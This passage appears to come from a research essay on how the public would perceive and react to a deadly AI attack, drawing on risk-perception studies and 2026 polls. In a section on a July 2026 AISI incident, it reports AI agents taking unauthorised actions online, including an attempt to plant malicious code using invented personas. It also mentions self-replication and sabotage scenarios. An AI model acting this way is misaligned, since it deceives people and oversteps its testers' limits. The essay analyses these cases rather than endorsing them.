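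Other experiments are less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews several of them. In one study of shared driving, people blamed the automated driver less when both it and the human had made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. None of these studies involved mass death, and a company that profits from an AI system may attract more anger than a user or a driver.

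There might also be a period when nobody knew whom to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. They learned only in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. The participants were not a sample of the public, but ordinary people would have even less information.

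### An adversary that may still be out there

The most important factor missing from the nine scales is hostile intent. Slovic and Weber wrote that terrorism differs from natural disasters and accidents because it involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent". Such an opponent may look for weak points in new defenses, so past frequency is a poor guide to the future, and a safety measure that worked last time may not work again. An AI system that attacked deliberately would share this feature with terrorists, unlike nuclear power.

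Intent can also change how people see the harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes an experiment by the psychologists Ames and Fiske, in which participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Participants who read that he had done it on purpose, so that employees would work harder, judged the pay cut to be more damaging to employees and their families than did those who read that it was a mistake, although the amount was the same. Ratings of dread or severity may therefore already include some of the effect of intent, in which case a separate scale for intent would overlap with them.

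Intent alone may not explain why people especially fear terrorism, though. In the theme-park experiment, motive mattered less than whether the event was terrorism, even though the comparisons of motive included accidents against deliberate crimes. Terrorism may frighten people partly because it suggests an organised enemy with more attacks to come. Fear of an AI attack could therefore depend heavily on whether people see it as a crime, a malfunction or an enemy's first attack.

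At least some people would probably see a destructive AI attack as the act of an agent. In another version of the bank-hacking story, the AI system wanted money to gain influence, so it chose both the goal and the means. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated it as much better able to foresee the harm than the human user (69.3 against 41.3). They blamed it almost exactly as much as the system that had chosen only the means, so people apparently hold an AI responsible even when the goal isn't its own.

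When an enemy causes a disaster, people may also not know whether the danger is over. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) lists malevolent intent and the lack of an "all clear" as the two basic differences between terrorism and other disasters. People can eventually tell that an earthquake has ended, but after a terrorist attack, more attackers may be in hiding. The Cato Institute has also published the argument that fear of Islamist terrorism lasted in the United States because the terrorism seemed to be part of a large, hostile, international conspiracy.

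An AI system could create the same doubt more literally, because software can be copied. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have found in advanced models. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing a hostile system from removing it altogether, because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Officials could show that they had switched off the machines that ran the attack, but it would be much harder to show that no copy existed elsewhere.

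Similar systems might alarm people even if there were no copies of the attacker. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 people read about an assistant, described as either an AI or a human, that carried out an ordinary task or deliberately sabotaged its employer's equipment as an excuse for falling behind. People who read about an AI saboteur thought worse of AIs in general, but those who read about a human saboteur did not think worse of humans in general. The wrongdoing was petty and the study measured moral judgment, not fear, so applying the result to mass killing is a large extrapolation. But it suggests that people could treat one AI's attack as evidence about all the others.

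Researchers could test these ideas with two more seven-point scales, one from accidental to deliberate harm and the other from "the danger is over" to "the same attacker could strike again". They would also have to add deliberate attacks by people to the list, because otherwise an AI attack would stand out on both scales just for being the only attack.

### Reasons to doubt an extreme score

The comparison with nuclear power is a little unfair, because it sets a disaster against a technology that runs safely most of the time. Suppose people rated a plane crash instead of aviation, and gave it 3.0 for involuntary, 1.5 for controllable, 6.5 for catastrophic, 6.0 for dread and 6.5 for certain to be fatal. Its index would be 2.4, compared with 1.5 for aviation, and would also be higher than nuclear power's.

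Nearly all of the remaining gap between the crash and the AI attack comes from voluntariness, since passengers choose to fly. A terrorist bombing would not differ from the AI attack even in this way, because its victims do not choose the risk. The calculation therefore supports the claim that people would dread a deadly AI attack far more than ordinary technologies, but not that they would dread it more than other attacks that killed as many people.

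AI's everyday usefulness is a weaker objection. In 2013 people rated nuclear power as more beneficial than the average item (58 against 42), yet still dreaded it most. Across the 30 items, perceived benefit had almost no relationship with perceived risk, though the researchers had told the people judging risk to ignore benefits. The attack has no benefits, so AI's usefulness would do little to make it seem less terrible. It could, however, help keep AI in general from getting the same ratings.

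Visible containment has a better chance of lowering the score. The dread axis of the 1987 map also covers whether a risk is easy to reduce and whether it is increasing. People who had watched engineers regain control might conclude that the danger was manageable, and would then see it as easier to reduce and less likely to be increasing. This would work only if they believed the containment was complete, so showing that no copies remained might calm them more than a quick shutdown.

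Finally, people's ratings of an imagined attack may differ from their reactions to a real one. In a 2009 survey reported in *Psychometric and Demographic Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Terrorist Threats* (Mumpower, Shi and colleagues, 2013), 924 American adults rated several terrorist threats, including a small nuclear explosion in a major city, which has never happened. Researchers can't check ratings like these against real reactions until the event occurs.

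A survey could overstate or understate how much people would dread a destructive AI attack. Slovic and Weber explain that people tend to give a rare disaster too much weight when they read a description of it, partly because the description provokes strong feelings. An imagined AI attack is a vivid description, so a survey might exaggerate the dread. When people learn about risks from their own experience, they tend to give rare disasters too little weight, because most of them never encounter one. But Slovic and Weber would expect people to overweight a rare disaster they had just lived through. Survey participants have not just spent three days in the cold, so a survey might also understate the dread.

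## How does one event become widespread fear?

If an AI system cut off one region's power for three days in cold weather, nearly everyone else in the country would learn about it from the news or from people they know. Their fear would depend on how the story made them feel and on how other people had changed it before it reached them.

### Judging by feeling

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by the good or bad feelings it gives them. It could explain how one event damages the reputation of a whole technology. People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is less useful, although a useful technology can be safe or dangerous. The German survey of opinions about AI found this pattern, which Alhakami and Slovic linked in 1994 to how a person generally feels about the hazard.

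Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two studies published in 2000. In one, they put people under time pressure, and the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger, as expected if people rely on feeling when they can't think things through. In the other, they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, to see whether this would also change their opinion of the one not mentioned.

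In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each person got only one kind of text. The low-benefit text about natural gas, for example, explained that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or running machinery.

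| What the text stressed | Expected feeling | Expected change in the other rating | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | bad | benefit falls | yes |
| Low risk | good | benefit rises | yes |
| High benefit | good | risk falls | yes |
| Low benefit | bad | risk rises | no |

An AI attack would resemble the case in the first row. People who read about a technology's dangers then rated it as less useful. After an AI attack on a power grid, people might likewise think less of AI in medicine, even though the medical software had not changed.

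The replication doesn't show that feeling causes the change. Efendic and colleagues say they did not test the mechanism and that a more cognitive explanation remains plausible. Someone who learns that a company played down a danger might calmly conclude that it also exaggerated the benefits. Participants also gave both sets of ratings in the same session, so the study didn't measure whether the effect lasts.

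### When the odds stop mattering

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or a chance of losing $20. These were the median answers:

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
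|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

As the chance of each rose from 1 to 99 percent, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. People offered about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock, when about 10 cents would have been in proportion to the $10 they offered to avoid a nearly certain one.

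The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. In one study, he asked students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised their offers by much less than tenfold, especially when he described the cancer in gruesome detail. Sunstein used the idea to explain why people may stay afraid of terrorism even after they learn that their chance of dying in an attack is tiny.

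Participants in the shock experiment could have given much the same answers without any strong emotion. People can easily work out 1 percent of $20, but a shock has no price, so participants may have guessed one and then adjusted it too little for the odds. They also only imagined the shock.

People do not always neglect probability. For example, extinction may worry them less than AI's present harms because it seems so unlikely. Probability neglect should be strongest when people can picture the outcome vividly, and few can picture extinction. After an attack, people would see photographs and learn the names of the dead, so an official estimate that another attack was very unlikely might do little to calm them.

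### Why a larger toll may not bring more fear

Psychic numbing is the finding that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the aid more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. The 4,500 lives were 41 percent of the smaller camp but less than 2 percent of the larger one.

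The logarithmic severity ratings in Baucum and John's experiment show a similar flattening. If $S$ is the rated severity and $N$ is the number of deaths, then

$$S = a + b\log_{10} N, \qquad \frac{dS}{dN} = \frac{b}{N \ln 10}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The second expression is how much one more death adds, and it shrinks as the toll grows. At 3,000 deaths, one more adds a hundredth of what it adds at 30.

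The death toll made no significant difference to fear in that experiment, so much of the fear after an AI attack might come simply from the fact that an AI system had killed people on purpose. An attack that killed a few hundred people could then cause nearly as much fear as one that killed many thousands, and a forecast that scaled public fear with the death toll would be badly wrong.

This probably stops being true for a very large toll. The refugee study measured concern for strangers, whereas someone who hears about an attack may also fear for their own family. And as the toll rises, fewer people would experience the attack only as news. Suppose everyone in a country of 340 million knows 600 people, and the victims are spread randomly across the country. If 3,000 people die, about 0.5 percent of the population will know a victim. If 300,000 die, about 41 percent will. The participants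 who read about imaginary attacks had lost nobody, so their answers are a poor guide to how a country would react if two in five people knew a victim.

### Accidents as signals

People can also take an event as a warning of worse to come. Slovic called the strength of that warning, apart from the harm the event did, its signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) explains the idea by comparing a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory. The wreck may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because railways are familiar and people think they understand them. The small accident may alarm the whole country if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology.

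A simple calculation shows how a harmless event can have a high signal value. Suppose people believe there is a 95 percent chance that a technology is well controlled, with a 1 percent risk of a serious incident each year, and a 5 percent chance that it is badly controlled, with a 40 percent risk. An incident then happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is badly controlled becomes

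$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68$$

After one incident, the expected chance of another the following year rises from about 3 percent to about 27 percent. The calculation doesn't include the number of victims. A train wreck would hardly change the expected chance of another, because people already have a good idea of how often trains crash.

These numbers are invented, and few people reason this precisely. But they show why signal value should be highest for hazards that people know little about. A destructive AI attack would be the first of its kind, so people would have no earlier record to compare it with.

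### From event to ripple effects

Most people hear other people's interpretations of an event before they decide what it means. Media, institutions and groups can strengthen or weaken the public response to an event, a process called the social amplification of risk. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the term from communications theory, in which everyone who passes on a message strengthens some parts of it, weakens others, and may add or drop some.

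Their example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much.

The process begins with an event, which can be an accident or just a report or discovery. The experts who assess it can be the first to select which dangers get attention. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already anxious about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that people were also breathing in the chemical from leaded petrol. As a result, politicians, journalists and the public heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air.

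The information then spreads through the news media and conversations among friends, neighbours and colleagues. Kasperson and colleagues name four things that can strengthen the response: the amount of coverage, open disagreement about the facts, dramatic presentation, and words that bring powerful images to mind, such as "mushroom cloud". During the Three Mile Island accident, people heard that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. Heavy coverage may raise concern even when it is accurate and balanced, because it keeps attention on one danger and reminds people of earlier failures.

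Next, people decide what the information means. They use shortcuts such as the affect heuristic, which is judging a risk by how it makes them feel, and they consider what the event suggests about future danger. They also follow the groups they belong to. Once political parties or movements disagree about a risk, people tend to interpret later news according to their side. A place or technology may also acquire a stigma, a lasting bad image that makes people avoid it.

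Finally, the effects spread beyond those directly involved. The Three Mile Island accident devastated the company that owned the plant. It also brought stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide, and it may have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. The effects can also reach competitors that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French producers of the cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales, including their own, fell by more than a quarter.

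Public reaction can change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

The same process can also weaken the response to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, driving without a seat belt, and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. All three are well-documented dangers that attracted little public interest at the time.

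### Can the framework predict anything?

The main criticism of the framework is that it explains public reactions only after they happen. It attributes spreading fear to social amplification of the risk and fading fear to social attenuation, so no outcome could count against it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 1988, calling their work a fledgling framework rather than a theory and saying that only time would show whether a theory built on it could predict how people respond to a new risk.

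Researchers could make the framework testable by, for example, measuring the amount of coverage, the level of disagreement and the drama of the headlines in the first week after an event, then predicting how worried people will be after three months. The framework would fail if heavily dramatised events were followed by no more fear than less dramatised ones. But it gives no weights for combining these measures, so two researchers could make opposite predictions from the same coverage.

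Critics also object to the word "amplification" because it implies a true level of risk that society then distorts. Kasperson and colleagues reject this reading in their 1988 article, writing that "there is no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They even say that amplification may correct technical estimates, which usually count deaths and damage but leave out harms such as the loss of trust in institutions.

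The reply is only partly convincing, because the article tries to explain why people react so strongly to risks that experts consider minor. It therefore uses the experts' estimates as its baseline, whether or not anyone calls them true. This does little harm when experts mostly agree, as they did about deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island. But experts disagree enormously about the danger from advanced AI, so researchers can measure whether public worry has grown but have no agreed estimate of the risk to compare it with.

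### The AISI incident of July 2026

A recent incident is a small test of these ideas. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* describes giving AI agents the same type of cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

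In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This was not a destructive AI attack as defined here, because nobody died and the agent was trying to complete the task its testers had set.

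Even the basic facts can sound reassuring or alarming. Agents misbehaved in 8 percent of all runs, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI urged readers to interpret the incident with caution, but also wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world.

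Headline writers mostly relayed the signal. Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, makes a small number of runs sound like a rampage. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses "rogue", which people associate with films about machines turning on their makers, and "again", which makes the incident part of a series. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, also linked the incident to earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected more such incidents.

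According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. If many people believed this, they would have seen the incidents as less of a warning about AI, but they might also have trusted the companies less.

The warnings of September 2026 were a different kind of signal because they came from people who build the technology. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight.

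The 1988 article lists events with a potentially high signal value and the message people may take from each. Three of them have close counterparts in 2026:

| Event in the 1988 list | Message people may take from it | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A report that chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | AISI reports that an agent tried to deceive real people without instructions to do so |
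| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | Agents go beyond the limits of tests at several organisations |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted | A researcher publicly quits Anthropic |

The last match is imperfect because an official who resigns in protest usually contradicts an employer who says that all is well, whereas in September the companies were giving warnings too. People may have thought the companies more honest for giving them, or concluded that the danger must be serious if even the sellers were worried.

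The incidents clearly affected the organisations involved, but effects on the public are much harder to find. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and introduced monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts after finding a fourth incident of its own.

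### Did the polls move?

The best available trend data come from Ipsos, which has polled Americans for Reuters since March 2026 on whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In August, 36 percent said it was. In the poll that ended on 20 September, after the resignation and the warnings, 39 percent did, the highest share so far.

A three-point rise is too small to be sure of. Lange gives the September poll's margin of error as 3 points. If the August poll was equally precise, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ points. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by three points or more about one time in six.

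The comparison is also weak evidence about the AISI incident's effect. AISI published its report on 4 August, so unless Ipsos finished its August interviews in the first few days of the month, the 36 percent already includes any immediate reaction. The two polls can only detect a change between August and September, when the warnings were the bigger news. Most people had heard about them, as 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

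YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links growing concern to a week of warnings about the technology. An earlier YouGov poll had already found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with more "somewhat" than "very" concerned. Because that total was so high, a frightening event might mainly move people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, a change that a combined figure would miss.

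Worry was also rising before the AISI incident, for other reasons. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that 53 percent of Americans surveyed in June worried that AI could threaten a job in their household. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that British adults increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. On 10 July, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that people were limiting their use largely because of privacy and security concerns. If opinion was already worsening by about a point a month, some of the later rise in worry would have happened without any incident or warning.

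Comparing polls from different companies would add to the problem. Roser (2026) compares five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the wording changed the numbers a good deal. In one survey, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. That could look like a 13-point jump from the 39 percent in September, but the two surveys used different questions. The same caution applies to the October polls in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which covered the pace of development and the effect on society.

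Few surveys repeat the same question for long enough to show how an event affects public fear. Our World in Data points to two YouGov series as rare exceptions. In one, YouGov asks working Americans whether they fear that machines will take their jobs, and in the other it asks whether robots will ever become more intelligent than humans. Neither question is about dread, and YouGov updates the series only twice a year, too rarely to separate the effect of an incident disclosed in August from that of a resignation in September.

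The polls are consistent with a small rise in worry after the warnings, but we can't tell from them whether the warnings caused it, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the effect of the AISI incident. To measure that effect, researchers would have had to interview the same people in late July and again in mid-August, and compare those who had heard about the incident with those who had not. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who follow AI news may have been growing more worried anyway.

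An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign people to read AISI's own account, a story with "went rogue" in the headline, or an article about something else, then have them rate AI on the dread scales. If the first two groups differed, the way the story was told would be the cause. Interviewing everyone again a month later would show whether the difference lasted.

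## Does dread turn into demands for regulation or bans?

Polls can show that people are worried about AI without showing what they want done about it. In a review from the early 1980s, Slovic and colleagues, the psychologists who mapped hazards by dread and unknown risk, wrote that a hazard's position on the map was a good guide to how people wanted it regulated, and that dread risk mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more people wanted it made safer and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Slovic repeated the claim in the 1987 *Science* article.

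People can want a hazard to be safer without wanting a law about it. Someone may want skiing to be safer but think better lessons would be enough. Most of the published correlations are about wanting more safety, so they test only part of the claim.

### The early evidence

In the 1978 study, items with a higher perceived risk tended to have higher risk-adjustment factors, meaning people wanted them made safer by a larger multiple. Fox-Glassman and Weber report a correlation of 0.66 when the factors came from the people who had judged risks, and 0.75 when they came from the people who had judged benefits. The 0.75 is the better evidence because the risk ratings and the factors came from different people.

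Slovic and colleagues later averaged the answers of 95 laypeople for each of 30 hazards and found a correlation of 0.81 between how risky a hazard seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be. Averaging inflates such correlations. When they compared individuals' views of one hazard at a time, the typical correlation was 0.43, and it fell below 0.20 for only two hazards. People who see a hazard such as nuclear power as riskier than others do therefore tend to want it made safer, but differences in perceived risk explain only about a fifth of the variation in how much safer they want it.

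None of these figures links dread directly to the wish for more safety. The argument goes through perceived risk: dreaded hazards seem riskier, and people want riskier hazards made safer. But two strong correlations don't guarantee a third. If $a$ is the correlation between dread and perceived risk, and $b$ is the correlation between perceived risk and the risk-adjustment factor, then the correlation between dread and the factor can be as low as

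$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With the 1978 values of 0.64 and 0.75, the lowest possible correlation is −0.03. If dread affects people's wishes only by raising perceived risk, the correlation would be $ab$, or 0.48. That is a reasonable guess, but the two published correlations are also compatible with no link.

### What people want after an accident

What people want done after an accident seems to depend on what they learn from it. Slovic and colleagues had 21 women rate ten imaginary accidents that differed in their death tolls and in how much they revealed about future danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, while a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new model of car suggests that every car of that model is dangerous. The women's ratings of grief and suffering closely followed the number of deaths. But they wanted to put more effort and money into finding the cause and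 preventing a repeat when the accident was more informative, and the death toll had no relationship with how much they wanted to spend.

In a follow-up study, 78 students considered an accident that killed one or two people for each of 30 hazards, and rated how strong a warning it would be. These ratings, called signal value, had a correlation of 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. Unknown risk doesn't reliably predict how risky people think a hazard is, but it predicted signal value better than dread risk did.

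If people saw a destructive AI attack as both dreadful and poorly understood, they would probably want a great deal done to prevent another, even if the attack had killed relatively few people. But this is an inference from small studies of imaginary accidents. The women who wanted more money spent on prevention also weren't necessarily asking for new laws, since the money could go to better engineering.

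### The link that vanished in 2013

When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 questionnaire, the correlation between perceived risk and the risk-adjustment factor fell to 0.19 among people who had judged risks and 0.25 among those who had judged benefits. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. With only 30 items, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.56. There may still have been a moderate link, but it is hard to believe it was as strong as 0.75.

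These are the figures for some of the items:

| Item | Perceived risk | Factor, people who judged risks | Factor, people who judged benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

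Participants thought handguns were the riskiest item on the list, but the average factor for handguns was about 1, which means they considered the present risk acceptable. People can think something is very dangerous and still not want it restricted, perhaps because they value the freedom to have it or doubt that a restriction would work.

An average of 1 can also hide strong disagreement. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept ten times the risk, the geometric mean of their answers is 1, although neither is content with the current risk. Participants agreed less about the factors in 2013, when the measure of agreement was between 0.21 and 0.28, than in 1978, when it was 0.50.

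Few people consider handguns or smoking mysterious or beyond anyone's control, so commercial aviation is a clearer counterexample to the claim about dread. Aviation had the second-highest score for dread risk, after nuclear power, yet participants would have accepted slightly more risk from it. Airlines already operate under strict rules, and people may dread plane crashes but still think those rules are strict enough.

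Some of the 2013 factors are hard to believe, though. If half of the people who judged risks thought police work was acceptable as it was, the other half would have to want it about 150 times safer to produce an average of 12.4. People also wanted skiing to be much safer but would have accepted riskier pesticides, which is odd. A few extreme answers or a mistake in matching the factors to the items could produce figures like these, and either could weaken the correlation with perceived risk. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt the old link but only weak evidence that no link exists.

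Fox-Glassman and Weber also tested whether the map predicts acceptable risk, which is perceived risk divided by the factor. Dread risk did not predict it. Items with higher scores on unknown risk had lower acceptable risks, but this may be mostly because obscure items such as food colouring had a low perceived risk to begin with, so the division gives a low number even when people are satisfied with the current level of risk.

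The wish for more safety may also fade once governments and companies have acted. In 2013, participants judged that an item should be safer only 26 percent of the time, about half as often as in 1978. Over roughly the same period, the proportion of Americans who smoked nearly halved, and firearm deaths fell from 16 to 10.4 per 100,000 people. But the 1978 participants came from an environmentally minded group, which may have had higher standards. If progress is part of the explanation, fear should lead to demands mainly when people think the existing rules have failed, as many would after an AI attack.

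### What the word "nuclear" does

An experiment can separate people's feelings about a technology from its measured danger. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) had 1,226 Americans choose a mix of energy sources to cut carbon dioxide emissions. According to Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support*, the goal was to halve emissions by 2050, and the options were wind, solar, natural gas, nuclear power, coal, and coal with carbon capture.

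*Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, by Dove and Clark, describes a study in which all participants saw the same statistics on the emissions and risks of different energy sources, including the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident. Half of them also saw the names of the energy sources.

People who saw the names gave nuclear power 6.6 percentage points less of the electricity supply. Abdulla and colleagues attribute the difference to dread, and calculate that it would lead people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050. Axios puts the shortfall at about 40 large reactors and says that, without the dread, nuclear power would provide over 25 percent of American electricity. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 6.6 points is only about a quarter of 25 percent. The 6.6-point figure is safer to rely on because it comes directly from what people chose.

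Dread may account for only part of this effect. Someone who reads "nuclear" may also think of waste, weapons or expensive construction. The shares also had to add up to 100 percent, so people who liked solar power could choose more of it once they knew which option it was, leaving less room for nuclear power even if they didn't dread it. The experiment measured the combined effect of all the names.

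Participants who saw the names still kept, on average, most of the nuclear power they would otherwise have chosen. Voters and governments have sometimes gone further in rejecting it. According to IPUR's *Nuclear power* (2026), a white paper from a Singapore institute that studies how the public understands risk, public opinion drove major policy changes in Italy and Germany after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

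But opinion also responds to policy. In 2020, 45 percent of people in France opposed building nuclear power plants and 29 percent supported it. By 2024, after the government had announced a large nuclear investment programme, opposition had fallen to 25 percent and support had risen to 48 percent. Energy prices also rose sharply during those years, so the announcement may not have caused the change. Still, opposition to the most dreaded technology on the old list fell by nearly half in four years, without any sign that nuclear power had become less capable of causing a disaster.

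### Risk, trust and support for banning AI

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how much it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk was the average of these four ratings.

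Respondents also rated their support for slowing AI and for banning it on scales from 1 to 7. The questions about slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. The questions about bans covered smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

The table shows how strongly perceived risk and trust predict support for each policy, holding the other predictors and people's backgrounds fixed. A coefficient of 0.59 means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk are, on average, 0.59 standard deviations higher in support.

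| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. The scales have similar spreads, so a person who rates AI's risk at 6 instead of 3 would score about 1.8 points higher on support for bans and 1.4 points higher on support for slowing AI. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of differences it explained from 28 to 46 percent for support for slowing AI and from 20 to 46 percent for support for bans.

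These figures don't show that raising perceived risk would increase support for a ban. Everyone answered only once, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may both rate its risks higher and support restricting it. The questions also overlap, since people who think AI will cause extinction would want to ban systems smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues measured whether people thought AI would do harm, not whether they dreaded it.

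On its own, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for either policy. But people who trusted the government more also tended to trust AI companies and AI technologies more, and that trust went with less support for regulation. Among people with the same level of trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted the government more wanted more regulation, perhaps because they expected it to work.

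People also don't need to trust the government much to think it can regulate AI. On seven-point scales, average trust in governments was 3.09, slightly below trust in companies (3.42). But when Bullock and colleagues asked whether governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively, the average answer was 4.79. People may see the government as untrustworthy but strong enough to restrain companies.

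Average support was nearly the same for slowing AI (4.79) and for the bans (4.71), and support for the two was correlated at 0.64. Many worried people seem to support whichever restriction an interviewer offers, so pollsters have to make them choose between restrictions to learn which one they prefer.

### Standards, a slowdown or a stop

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, Americans chose among four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 38 percent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

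At least 43 percent of Americans were therefore worried about human survival but did not choose to stop development. These views are compatible, because someone can think a disaster is possible without thinking it likely or close. Some may also expect AI to bring large benefits, or fear that China would continue if American companies stopped. The option to stop allowed development to resume once somebody had evaluated the systems, so it resembles a licence requirement more than a permanent ban.

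Independent safety standards were more popular than either. Eighty-six percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet them, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 13 percent supported the standards without sharing that concern. They may have been worried about fraud, privacy or children instead. Distrust probably adds to the support, because 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

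However, the 86 percent doesn't mean that people preferred standards to a slowdown, because they weren't asked to choose between them. Safety standards also sound reasonable, so few people would oppose them, and the only drawback mentioned in the question was slower development. Support could fall if the standards made a popular product more expensive or took it off the market.

### When fear goes with support for weapons

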